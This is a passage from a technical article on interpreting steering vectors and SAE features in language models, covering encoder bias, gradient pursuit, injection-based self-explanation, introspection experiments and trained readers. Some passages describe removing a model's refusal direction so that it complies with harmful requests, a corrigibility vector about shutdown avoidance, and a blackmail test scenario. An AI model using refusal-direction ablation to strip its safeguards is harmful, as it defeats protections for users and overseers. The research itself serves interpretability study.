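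Mayne and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The first is that a steering vector lies outside the range of inputs the SAE was trained on. To show this, they encoded their corrigibility vector and an all-zero vector, which has no content to describe. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both. The strongest, number 4888, activated at 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the second strongest at 36.34 and 35.94. A description based on the strongest features would therefore mostly describe the encoder's bias, b_enc.

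Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 regardless of the text, and the encoder has learned a large positive bias that cancels it. A steering vector lacks this negative component, so the bias makes the feature fire.

The second cause, which doesn't depend on the bias, is that an SAE represents its input as a sum of features with weights of zero or more. This suits activations, since a concept is either present to some degree or absent. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can also contain features with negative weights.

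Suppose v = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are features of length 1 at right angles to each other. An idealised encoder with no bias takes the dot product of v with each feature and replaces negative results with zero:

z₁ = f₁ · v = 1

z₂ = f₂ · v = −1, which becomes 0

The reconstruction is f₁ alone. The squared length of v is 1 + 1 = 2 and that of f₁ is 1, so the reconstruction loses half the squared length. If f₁ stands for deferring to the user and f₂ for wanting to avoid shutdown, the list includes deference but omits that the vector also pushes against self-preservation, which someone checking a model's safety would want to know. Running −v through this ideal encoder as well would recover f₂, but with a real encoder the bias would dominate that result too.

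Such losses are common in practice. The corrigibility vector was built from two sets of prompts, and 51.2 per cent of the features that fired on either set fired more strongly on the prompts that did not show corrigibility.

A negative component can also make the SAE activate a different feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it, and the SAE gave it an activation of zero. Feature 3517 points nearly the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to feature 14004. It rarely fired on either set of prompts, but it fired on the steering vector because moving away from 14004 means moving towards 3517. If the worked case had a third feature f₃ of length 1, at right angles to f₁ and with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to f₂, its dot product with v would be 0.82. The encoder would list f₃ right behind f₁, even though v was made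 without it.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting the resulting feature lists. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative weights. However, each difference carries the errors of two reconstructions. The method also needs the original pairs of prompts, so it doesn't work on a vector supplied without them or one produced by gradient descent.

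### Fitting the coefficients instead

Another approach ignores the encoder and searches the dictionary of decoder directions for the few features whose weighted sum is closest to v. Trying every combination from a large dictionary would take too much computation, so researchers use approximate searches such as gradient pursuit, which a Google DeepMind team applied to SAEs in 2024. Gradient pursuit starts with an empty list of features, so all of v is unexplained. It adds the feature with the largest dot product with the unexplained part, then adjusts the weights of all the listed features by a step that reduces the squared error. It then recalculates the unexplained part and repeats until the list reaches a chosen length.

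The calculation does not use the encoder bias, which removes the first of the two problems. The second depends on whether the search allows negative weights. If it allows only positive weights, then for v = f₁ − f₂ it selects f₁ and stops, because no other feature reduces the error. If the dictionary also contains f₃, the search can continue to f₁ + 0.82f₃. This accounts for 84 per cent of the squared length of v, even though it has f₃ in place of −f₂, so a close fit does not guarantee that the listed features are the right ones. If the search allows negative weights, it can find f₁ − f₂ exactly. But in a real dictionary, where many features point in nearly opposite directions, several signed lists may fit about equally well and suggest different meanings. Gurnee and colleagues also use gradient pursuit with positive weights to express steering vectors in J-lens directions, so their lists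 can also omit a subtracted direction.

The most encouraging example is a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Removing such a direction from the residual stream at every layer makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers extracted the direction by comparing the original model's weights with those of a version already altered in this way. They then used gradient pursuit to rebuild the direction from two SAE features at layer 16. Judging by their top-activating texts, both features related to refusal, and one fired more on apologies.

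Removing the rebuilt direction from the model suppressed refusals better than removing the original, and nearly as well as a direction optimised for the purpose, without lowering the model's score on a standard knowledge test. The same two features also ranked highest when the researchers encoded harmful and harmless texts separately and subtracted the averages, much as Mayne and colleagues suggest. This makes the features less likely to be an accident of the search. Still, the evaluation used only 100 samples, and the results varied with the number of features allowed.

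The method worked less well on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. The researchers built that vector from multiple-choice questions and fitted three features to it. One fired on answers, some of them wrong, another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the third fired in multiple-choice questions after an answer had been given. The rebuilt vector steered Phi-3 Mini less effectively than the original. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced the steering. It is unclear from the list alone why the search chose these odd-looking features. The vector may have partly encoded the format of the questions, in which case the list was informative, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for sycophancy, so the search returned the nearest substitutes.

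### What a list leaves out

Token lists break up any concept that lacks a token of its own. In a test where a model discovers compromising emails, the J-lens returned "black" where the concept was blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with about 12,700 whole words, which returned "blackmail". For each word, Claude wrote short passages ending just before the word would appear. The word's direction is the average activation at the end of those passages, corrected for what is common to all words. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and each one takes a few hundred runs of the model. Lists of SAE features avoid this difficulty, but any faults in the features' labels carry over to the list. If a direction contains the Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", the list will include that label even when steering with the direction removes disclaimers.

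A larger vocabulary would not show how the items in a list are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that the three concepts are present but not how they are connected. The missing relations matter more in a list with "doctor", "patient" and "lying", which could describe either a doctor lying to a patient or a patient lying to a doctor.

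Whoever summarises the list has to infer how its items are related. Lee and colleagues show a feature whose top tokens include "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", with the summary "Travel documentary filmmaking across global locations." The summary "cameras used by mountaineers" would fit those tokens just as well. Even when every item on the list is correct, the summary needs the same tests as any other description.

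Gurnee and colleagues also experimented with lists of phrases. They trained one model to propose short phrases for an activation and another to turn the phrases into directions, rewarding the first when the directions added up to something close to the activation. On the blackmail test, the first model's output included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which partly preserve who does what to whom. They trained this version on activations rather than on steering vectors or SAE features.

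## Injecting a direction into an untrained model and asking what it means

A language model can also describe a direction without first producing a ranked list. Researchers write a prompt that asks about an unspecified word and put the direction where that word would be. The direction then passes through the same layers as ordinary words, so the model can answer in a full sentence that relates several concepts. The model that writes the description needs no extra training and is usually the model being studied.

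### From activations to directions

Researchers first did this with activations. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme with two runs. In the first run, the model processes an ordinary text, and the researcher copies the activation at one token and layer. In the second, the model processes a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and the researcher overwrites the vector at X with the copied activation. The second prompt contains nothing of the original text, so anything the answer gets right about that text came from the copied vector or the model's general knowledge. When the researchers copied the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from progressively higher layers, the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander himself. The logit lens is a special case in which the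 researcher puts the vector straight into the last layer and the model does no further processing.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed much the same method at about the same time in *SelfIE*. They overwrote five placeholder tokens at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and asked the model to summarise the "message". On descriptions of text-based game worlds, the model's answers recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the information about the state of an object, about as much as a probe trained on 100 examples.

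Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has named the content of the vector. An answer such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" may come from an activation that contains only Mount Everest. They therefore score each token t_i of the answer by how much the injection raises its probability, given the tokens before it:

score = P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens, injection) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

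The words about tourism would score low because they are likely after "Mount Everest" with or without the injection. A low score does not mean a word is wrong. "Everest" may also score low, because "Mount" already makes it likely.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (August 2024) applied the method to SAE features in *Self-explaining SAE features*. Their prompt contains the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and the start of its answer, "The meaning of the word 'X' is", followed by an opening quotation mark. At layer 2, they replace the vector at each X with the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a number, and the model then completes the sentence. The researcher has to choose this number because a direction, unlike an activation, has no natural length.

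### Two injection rules

Replacement discards the vector r that the model computed at the placeholder:

r′ = s v/‖v‖

Here v is the direction, ‖v‖ is its length, and the injection strength s is the length of the new vector. Norm-matched addition keeps r and adds the direction to it:

r′ = r + α‖r‖ v/‖v‖

The strength α is relative to the length of r, so α = 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as r. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule because the raw length of its concept vectors grew about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B. With a fixed multiplier, the injection strength would have differed at every layer.

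Suppose that r = (4, −3) in the two-entry model, which has length 5, and that v is the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and is at right angles to r. Replacing r using s = 10 gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction as v. Adding v with α = 0.2 gives (4.6, −2.2), whose cosine similarity to v is 0.20. Adding it with α = 2 gives (10, 5), and the similarity rises to 0.89. After a weak addition, the vector therefore still mostly represents the placeholder.

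Replacement at layer 2 also leaves traces of the placeholder, because earlier layers have already passed information from it to later tokens. A commenter on the Kharlapenko post noticed that explanations at high strengths drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder was "X". The commenter got more consistent answers by shortening the prompt and replacing "X" with a token that stands for unreadable text.

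### Choosing the strength

The answer depends heavily on s. When s was too low, Kharlapenko and colleagues got a range of contradictory meanings for the same feature. When it was too high, they got generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Both kinds of answer are fluent dictionary definitions, so a reader can't tell from their style that the strength is wrong. The range that works is often narrow and differs between features, so researchers have to find it for each feature.

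A likely reason is that each transformer block rescales its input to a standard length, but its output is added to the unscaled residual stream. The block after a replacement therefore receives almost the same input whether s is 5 or 500, and its output is about the same size in both cases. The outputs of a few blocks outweigh the injected vector when s is small, but they barely change it when s is very large, so the model cannot turn it into the kind of vector that its later layers normally use.

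Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find the right strength automatically, using two measures that don't require anyone to read the answers. One measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the residual stream at layer 16 on the last token of the prompt. It indicates whether the direction has reached the place where the answer begins. If it stays low at every strength, the method will usually fail on that feature. But it keeps rising after the answers have become generic, so the strength that maximizes it is a poor choice.

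The other measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t. Entropy is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Entropy often dipped at strengths between 30 and 50, close to the strength that gave the best explanation, but it was usually lowest at a weaker strength and sometimes at zero, where the feature has no effect. The researchers rescaled both measures and combined them in a weighted difference that is higher when self-similarity is high and entropy is low. The best strength was among the top three by this combined score much more often than by either measure alone.

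None of these measures checks whether the answer is correct. One feature, which fires on "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity although the model misinterpreted it. Later methods replace this search by learning a scale or a small map from labelled directions.

### Comparison with automatic labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the method on half of the layer 6 features of Gemma 2B on Neuronpedia, leaving out features whose self-similarity was always low. They generated 32 explanations for each feature, at strengths from 0 to 200, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge whether they agreed with the existing label. Agreement was about 51 per cent with all 32 explanations and 54 per cent with only the top three by the combined score. Keeping only the top three did not lower agreement on average, but it discarded the right answer for some features.

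They then examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, but not a strict one, they accepted explanations that gave a word's meaning without identifying the word.

| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the automatic label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 35 | 39 |
| Neither correct | 15 | 15 |
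| Feature too hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The model's own explanations clearly beat the automatic labels under the lenient standard and tie with them under the strict one. The difference comes from features such as one that fires most strongly on the word "compile", where the automatic label named the word and the model defined it. The verdicts are somewhat noisy, because the stricter standard increased the number of cases in which both were judged correct, which should not happen. The researchers were also judging their own method, with no independent answer to check against.

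The comparison is limited mainly by Neuronpedia's labels, which came from GPT-3.5, a model that was already weak in 2024 and was given only a few top-activating passages per feature. The experiment therefore shows that a model with two billion parameters can describe its own features about as well as a cheap labelling pipeline, but not that it could match a good one. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not claim that their method was the better choice. Its advantages are that it needs no corpus or larger model and makes different mistakes.

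Some of these mistakes happen because the prompt asks for a meaning, which not every feature has. Another feature in the same model fires on words that begin with "Char". The model described it as a gift, probably from "charity", or as something pleasant or charming, and a reader couldn't guess the real pattern from these definitions. The researchers therefore added a prompt that asks the model to repeat "X" four times, which sometimes recovers the token itself. Failures of this prompt are also easier to notice, because the model usually produces a blank or the word "repeat".

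### Asking whether a model notices an injected concept

Asking about the meaning of X assumes that X has one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, tested whether Claude models noticed an injection at all. He made steering vectors for 50 randomly chosen words in much the same way as Pepper and colleagues made their topic vectors. In the test prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

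A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model steered towards bread tends to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the test, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

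Injection strength mattered in much the same way as in self-explanation. If the injection was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. If it was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust. Opus 4.1 also sometimes detected negated concept vectors and, at high strength, random vectors. The words it gave for these, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. If so, it can notice a vector and still give a description that isn't based on it.

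Replications on open models also found that a model can notice an injection without correctly naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models on 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those wrong answers were "apple". Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection and naming in Gemma-3-27B to largely separate mechanisms, with naming in later layers. They also removed the model's refusal direction, on the theory that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, and detection rose sharply.

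| Replication | Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, best layer for each rate | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, best layer for each rate | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues, refusal direction removed | Gemma-3-27B | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
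| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B with a gray image | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the prompts, concepts, strengths and scoring rules differ. Some detections may also reflect a readiness to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers Qwen reported an injection just as often when asked about a different model as when asked about itself, although at some layers it did so clearly more often when asked about itself. Researchers also dispute whether such reports count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may only notice that something is unusual.

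Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the newest replication on six models that accept images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B did best at layer 37 of 62 with an injection strength of α = 0.2. At 0.1 it usually failed to detect the injection, and at 0.4 it reported the concept as an object in the blank image in 51 per cent of trials. The other five models worked best at strengths between 0.8 and 1.3, and none detected and named more than 10 per cent of the concepts.

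As a control, they asked Gemma only for the first word that came to mind, using the same vectors at the same strength. It gave the exact concept in 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with 31.3 per cent when the prompt asked about an injected thought. Asking a reader directly can therefore draw out content that steering alone would seldom bring into the answer. But some context makes detection less accurate. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B detected injections with 75.2 per cent accuracy under one prompt. Adding a document favourable to introspection reduced accuracy to 37.9 per cent, largely because the false-alarm rate rose to 97 per cent.

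Smaller models do better on questions that don't require them to name a concept. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B could often tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, at least for injections in early layers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to identify which of ten tokens had received a vector, and were right more often than the 10 per cent expected by chance. Success on such tasks shows that a model registers the injection, but not that it could describe the direction.

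### Describing vision features on a blank image

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts at the positions where the model receives the image, and Gemma then described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to describe features of the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns an image into vectors. The language model attached to the encoder writes the descriptions. It has learned to describe images from those vectors but has not been trained on single directions.

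They trained SAEs with 8,192 features each on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. To describe a feature, they gave the model a plain white image, added the feature's decoder direction at every position in the encoder, and asked for one sentence about the "highlighted element". They chose how strongly to add the direction using a validation set of 500 features. For comparison, they had the same model describe the five images that activated the feature most, with a heat map showing where it was active. In a hybrid method, they showed the model those five images and also added the direction.

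One test is a visual form of generation scoring. An image generator draws pictures from the description. The score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction added to a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heat maps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images and the direction | 0.838 | 0.833 |

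The white image alone gives the weakest descriptions, though they clearly depend on the direction. On 1,000 Gemma features, the score was 0.691 with the real directions and 0.439 with random ones of the same length. The method also avoids a common mistake of descriptions based on top images. If a feature responds to branches and most photographs of branches contain a bird, the top images suggest a bird. For one such feature, the model wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from the images, but described thin, intertwining branches from the direction alone. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma features on which the two methods differed most, and for 125 of them the model described a background from the direction and an animal from the images. The hybrid still made this mistake for 116, so its higher scores must come mostly from something other than avoiding it.

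Larger readers gave better descriptions, with scores rising from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 12-billion and 27-billion versions while the encoder stayed the same. But when given the white image without any added direction, the 27-billion version described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models described a blank white space. It is therefore worth recording a large reader's answer to the same prompt without an injection, and distrusting descriptions that resemble it.

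The more closely a description from the top images resembled the one from the white image, the better it scored on generated pictures. A researcher could use this agreement to pick out reliable descriptions before running any tests.

The commenter on the Kharlapenko post informally tried a similar hybrid for text, pasting five to ten top-activating passages into the prompt, replacing the activating word in each with a placeholder, and injecting the direction at the placeholders. For the "compile" feature, the model named the word at every strength from 10 to 100, so the choice of strength mattered much less. However, the model may have guessed the word from the surrounding text, and the commenter did not report how often it could do so without the direction. The same approach failed on a feature that fires on pairs of names.

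## Training a reader on directions that already have labels

Training a reader removes much of the guesswork about injection strength. Public SAEs come with automatically generated labels for very large numbers of features, and each labelled feature can be a training example, with the direction as input and the label as target output. Researchers either train a small map that transforms the direction before it enters an unchanged model, or fine-tune the model itself.

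### A small map in front of a frozen model

Pepper and colleagues keep all the model's weights fixed. They use almost the same prompt as Kharlapenko and colleagues, which asks for the meaning of a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's embedding with f(h), where h is the direction scaled to length 1. Their simplest successful map is

f(h) = a h + b

The scale a is a single number, and the bias b is a vector that stays the same for every direction. If the residual stream has d entries, the map has d + 1 trainable numbers, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B.

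Suppose training in the two-entry model produces a = 5 and b = (4, −3). The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1), and its negative becomes (−3, −4) + (4, −3) = (1, −7). A zero vector becomes the bias, (4, −3).

The training loss is the standard one for language models, computed only on the label:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | prompt with f(h), y₁ … y_{t−1})

Here y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the label, followed by a closing quotation mark and an end marker. Gradient descent adjusts a and b to raise the probability that the frozen model, given f(h), assigns to the label.

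For SAE features, Pepper and colleagues used decoder directions from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and from SAEs released by the interpretability company Goodfire. Each direction had one automatic label. They also used the topic vectors from their retrieval test, with about 17 descriptions per topic written by Claude. They compared maps of increasing size on directions held out from training:

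| Map | Trained numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, f(h) = h | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The fourth map adds a low-rank matrix, so it can treat up to 64 directions specially and otherwise leaves the input unchanged.

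### What the bias contributes

On SAE features, the best map lowers the loss by 3.22. Learning a scale accounts for 0.29 of this reduction, and adding the bias accounts for another 2.76 (about 85 per cent).

The bias is the same for every direction, so it cannot carry information about a particular feature. It can only convey what labels are like in general, such as their length, style and usual subjects. The loss counts every token of the label, including the closing quotation mark, so a model that merely answers in the right form scores much better than one that writes a rambling dictionary entry. The 85 per cent figure is therefore not the share of the meaning that the bias supplies.

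Pepper and colleagues isolated the bias by feeding the maps a zero vector. The model still produced fluent descriptions. Its output was "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" with the map trained on Goodfire features, and "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" with the map trained on topics. These descriptions are ungrounded because there was no direction to describe. They can serve as a baseline, like a vision-language model's answer to a white image without an injection.

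In another experiment, they trained a map on Goodfire labels converted to capital letters and then varied the strength of the direction. At a strength of 0.5 every description was in capitals, and at 5.5 only 1.4 per cent were. Descriptions activated their features most often at 2.1. One feature fires on code that waits for an event, such as a mouse click, and then calls a function. At 0.5 its description was "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which could describe almost any feature. At 1.3 it was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and at 5.5 the feature was wrongly described as a preposition, "on" or "at".

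Strength therefore still matters after training, but the failures are different. A weak direction now gets a generic label because the bias dominates. A wider range of strengths works, and more features get a working description at all six strengths that Pepper and colleagues try.

Pepper and colleagues looked at the features where the description that scored best on detection differed most from the one that scored best on generation. In 17 of the 20 most extreme cases for each map, the best description for generation came from a higher strength. The remaining sensitivity is therefore useful, because users can lower the strength to get a broad category or raise it to get the core concept.

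### Why a larger map helps with topics but not with SAE features

A full matrix can map each direction differently, and on SAE features this flexibility lets it largely memorise its training labels. Its loss falls to 0.64 on the training features but stays at 1.74 on unseen ones. The low-rank map does better on unseen features with about one thirtieth as many parameters. On topic vectors, however, the full matrix gives the best result of all.

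Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to how many dimensions the vectors occupy. More than 90 per cent of the variance in the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, whereas the SAE directions fill nearly all 4,096. When the inputs occupy only 200 dimensions, the matrix has in effect about 0.8 million parameters (200 × 4,096), because its action on the other dimensions hardly matters. With SAE features, all 16.8 million parameters matter, which is enough for the matrix to act as a lookup table for tens of thousands of training directions.

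The number of labels does not explain why a full matrix overfitted on SAE features but not on topics, even though topics came with 17 descriptions each and SAE features with only one. Pepper and colleagues found that a full matrix trained with one label per topic kept improving on unseen topics, while one trained with six labels per SAE feature still overfitted. These controls do not prove that dimension is the cause, because the two datasets also differ in quality. The automatic SAE labels contain many errors, which a large map can memorise, whereas Claude wrote the topic descriptions from known titles.

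The choice of map matters even more when the directions to be described differ from the training data. With the full matrix trained on topics, texts written from its descriptions activated Goodfire SAE features 32.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for the untrained method. Training only a scale and a bias on the same topics raised the rate to 47.0 per cent. Maps trained on SAE features transferred poorly to topics, ranking the right topic first for at most 8.7 per cent of topic vectors.

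For a steering vector, a map trained on contrastive vectors is therefore a better choice than one trained on SAE labels. Layers are less of a concern, because a single map trained on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 separate maps. It is uncertain whether the topic results extend to behaviours, because all the topic vectors come from requests that begin "Tell me about" and differ only in subject. A vector for politeness or refusal may lie outside the 200 dimensions the map has learned to use.

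The topic map is very accurate on the kind of vector it was trained on. With a single description per vector, the full matrix ranked the correct topic first out of 49,637 in 82.9 per cent of cases, compared with 0.04 per cent without training. The headline figure of 94 per cent comes from generating six descriptions at different strengths and counting only the one that ranks the correct topic highest. The 82.9 per cent figure is a better guide to practice, because someone who doesn't know the topic can't tell which of the six descriptions is best.

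### Whether a reader can beat its own labels

On SAE features, the trained maps produced descriptions that often scored higher than the labels they had learned from. The comparison on Llama-3.3-70B used held-out features and the best of six candidate descriptions per method:

| Source of the six candidates | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Map with scale, bias and low-rank matrix | 69.7% | 0.747 |
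| Map with scale and bias | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Automatic label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Automatic label repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| No training | 48.1% | 0.538 |

Pepper and colleagues summarise this as 70 against 50 per cent. Six copies of one label leave nothing to choose from, so the paraphrased labels are a fairer baseline, and using them cuts the lead from 20 points to 9. Even this comparison somewhat favours the maps, because six strengths give six different attempts, while paraphrases of a wrong label are all wrong.

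The lead also varies with the model and the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best map only tied with the automatic labels on detection, at an F1 of 0.722. On Gemma-2-9B, the best map had a hit rate of 38.9 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for the paraphrased labels.

The advantage is largest for the event-listener feature, whose automatic label almost never activated it. The untrained model called it "a small hill or mound of earth" at one strength and a formal meeting at another. With the trained map, the model described event handlers at all three strengths tried, and its descriptions had hit rates between 98 and 100 per cent. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked this case. Among 4,541 held-out Goodfire features of the 8B model, they found 30 for which no version of the label activated the feature but a description from the map did so in ten out of ten texts. In Llama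 Scope, the same was true of 87 out of 3,243 features.

They explain the result by analogy with regression, where a line fitted to many noisy points can lie closer to the truth than most of the points do. If the errors in the labels are random, they cancel out, and the map learns the consistent relation between directions and meanings. A map with 4,097 parameters is too small to memorise individual mistakes, and it was not trained on the labels of the features used to test it.

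This account is plausible but incomplete. Errors that many labels share do not cancel. Goodfire's labels often begin with "The assistant is", and the zero-vector outputs show that the map learned to reproduce this phrase. The knowledge also does not have to come from the labels. A map trained only on Wikipedia topics, with no SAE labels, raised the hit rate on Goodfire features from 36.4 to 47.0 per cent. The frozen model must already have been able to interpret many of these directions, and training mostly converted them into a form it could use. If so, label quality matters less than the regression analogy implies, at least for a map this small.

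### Fine-tuning the layers above the injection

Fine-tuning gives the reader far more room to adapt, but it didn't help much when Pepper and colleagues tried it on their own data. They used LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to a model's weights. The fine-tuned reader put the right topic first in 81.6 per cent of cases, compared with 82.9 per cent for the map. Its hit rate on Goodfire features was 62.3 per cent, compared with the map's 59.2 per cent.

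Meng and colleagues go further and retrain the upper part of the model. They add the feature's decoder direction at the layer of Gemma 3 that the SAE was trained on, at the last four tokens of the prompt. The prompt describes an upcoming "internal intervention" and ends with "The target concept is:". They use norm-matched addition with α = 0.2, where the norm is the average over the vectors at those four positions.

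Everything up to the injection layer, including the embeddings, stays frozen, because changing it would alter the residual stream at the injection point, and the SAE's directions might no longer mean the same thing. Training updates the layers above the injection layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The loss again covers only the label's tokens.

The labels needed heavy filtering. Meng and colleagues first checked 200 random features of one Gemma 3 27B SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5 per cent of the full sample) had an accurate label. The team then had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rate every candidate pair of feature and label in two rounds, and trained the reader on up to 48,000 pairs that passed.

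The main score is the share of descriptions that agree with the existing label. For the 27-billion-parameter reader, with injection at layer 16, it was as follows:

| Test features | Untrained | 1,500 training pairs | 48,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that met the training standard | 1.6% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that met a stricter standard | 1.2% | 41.3% | 56.1% |
| 200 low-numbered features that met the stricter standard | 2.5% | 74.0% | 80.5% |

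The choice of low-numbered features has a large effect on the result, and the stricter standard for labels has little. These SAEs are trained to give low-numbered features priority in reconstructing activations. The 80.5 per cent figure therefore applies to a favourable subset of the dictionary, and someone who picks a well-labelled feature at random should expect a little over half.

The untrained scores make the gain look larger than it is, because the untrained model had one attempt, at one strength, with a prompt designed for the trained version. Kharlapenko and colleagues got about 51 per cent from a much smaller untrained model by trying 32 explanations for each of the more promising features. The jump from 1,500 examples is still large, which suggests that the model needs few examples to learn how to respond to an injected direction, and that further labels mainly help with the harder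 features.

Agreement is also a lenient standard, because the judge accepts descriptions that are broader or narrower than the label, or strongly associated with it. The judge is the same Qwen3 model that filtered the labels, so a weakness in that model could affect both which features were tested and how their descriptions were judged.

### Layer, model size and injection strength

With 12,000 training pairs for every reader, agreement on features that met the training standard fell from early layers to late ones and rose with the size of the model:

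| Reader | A quarter of the way up | Half | Two thirds | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

Meng and colleagues suggest that a direction injected late has fewer layers left to process it. A reader for late features also has fewer trainable layers, because their design trains only the layers above the injection. Late features may themselves be harder to describe. The experiment cannot separate these causes, since every column uses a different SAE. Training a reader that receives late directions at an early layer would help separate them.

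Agreement barely changed between strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, but it dropped to 18.9 per cent at 0.01. Meng and colleagues trained a separate reader for each strength and tested it at that same strength. The result shows that training works at many strengths, but not that a trained reader can handle strengths it wasn't trained on. Trained readers may therefore still be limited to narrow ranges, as untrained readers were.

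### Other dictionaries and other models

A reader would save little work if every new SAE needed its own reader, so Meng and colleagues tested their 27B reader on features from another SAE, trained separately on the same layer with a quarter as many features. Without further training, the reader reached 64.4 and 65.9 per cent agreement on the two general test sets, higher than on the original SAE, but only 56.5 per cent on low-numbered features. It had evidently learned something about the space at that layer rather than just memorising one SAE's features.

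Features from other models need a translation. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through a small Gemma model and the 27B model, and trained an affine map to predict the larger model's activation at each token from the smaller one's:

A(x) = W x + c

A direction is a change in an activation, so its translation is the change it causes in the output:

A(x + v) − A(x) = W v

The constant c cancels, and the method needs no labels from the small model. On the training standard, the 1B model's translated features scored 18.2 per cent with the 27B reader, about the same as the 17.6 per cent scored with a reader built from the 1B model itself. The 4B model's translated features did worse with the 27B reader, scoring 32.8 per cent against 37.6 per cent with a reader built from the 4B model. A far stronger reader therefore helped little. Either the linear translation loses much of what the small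 model encodes, or the small models' features are hard to describe by any method. The models in both pairs belong to one family and share a tokenizer, which made it possible to match their activations token by token.

### Combined and reversed directions

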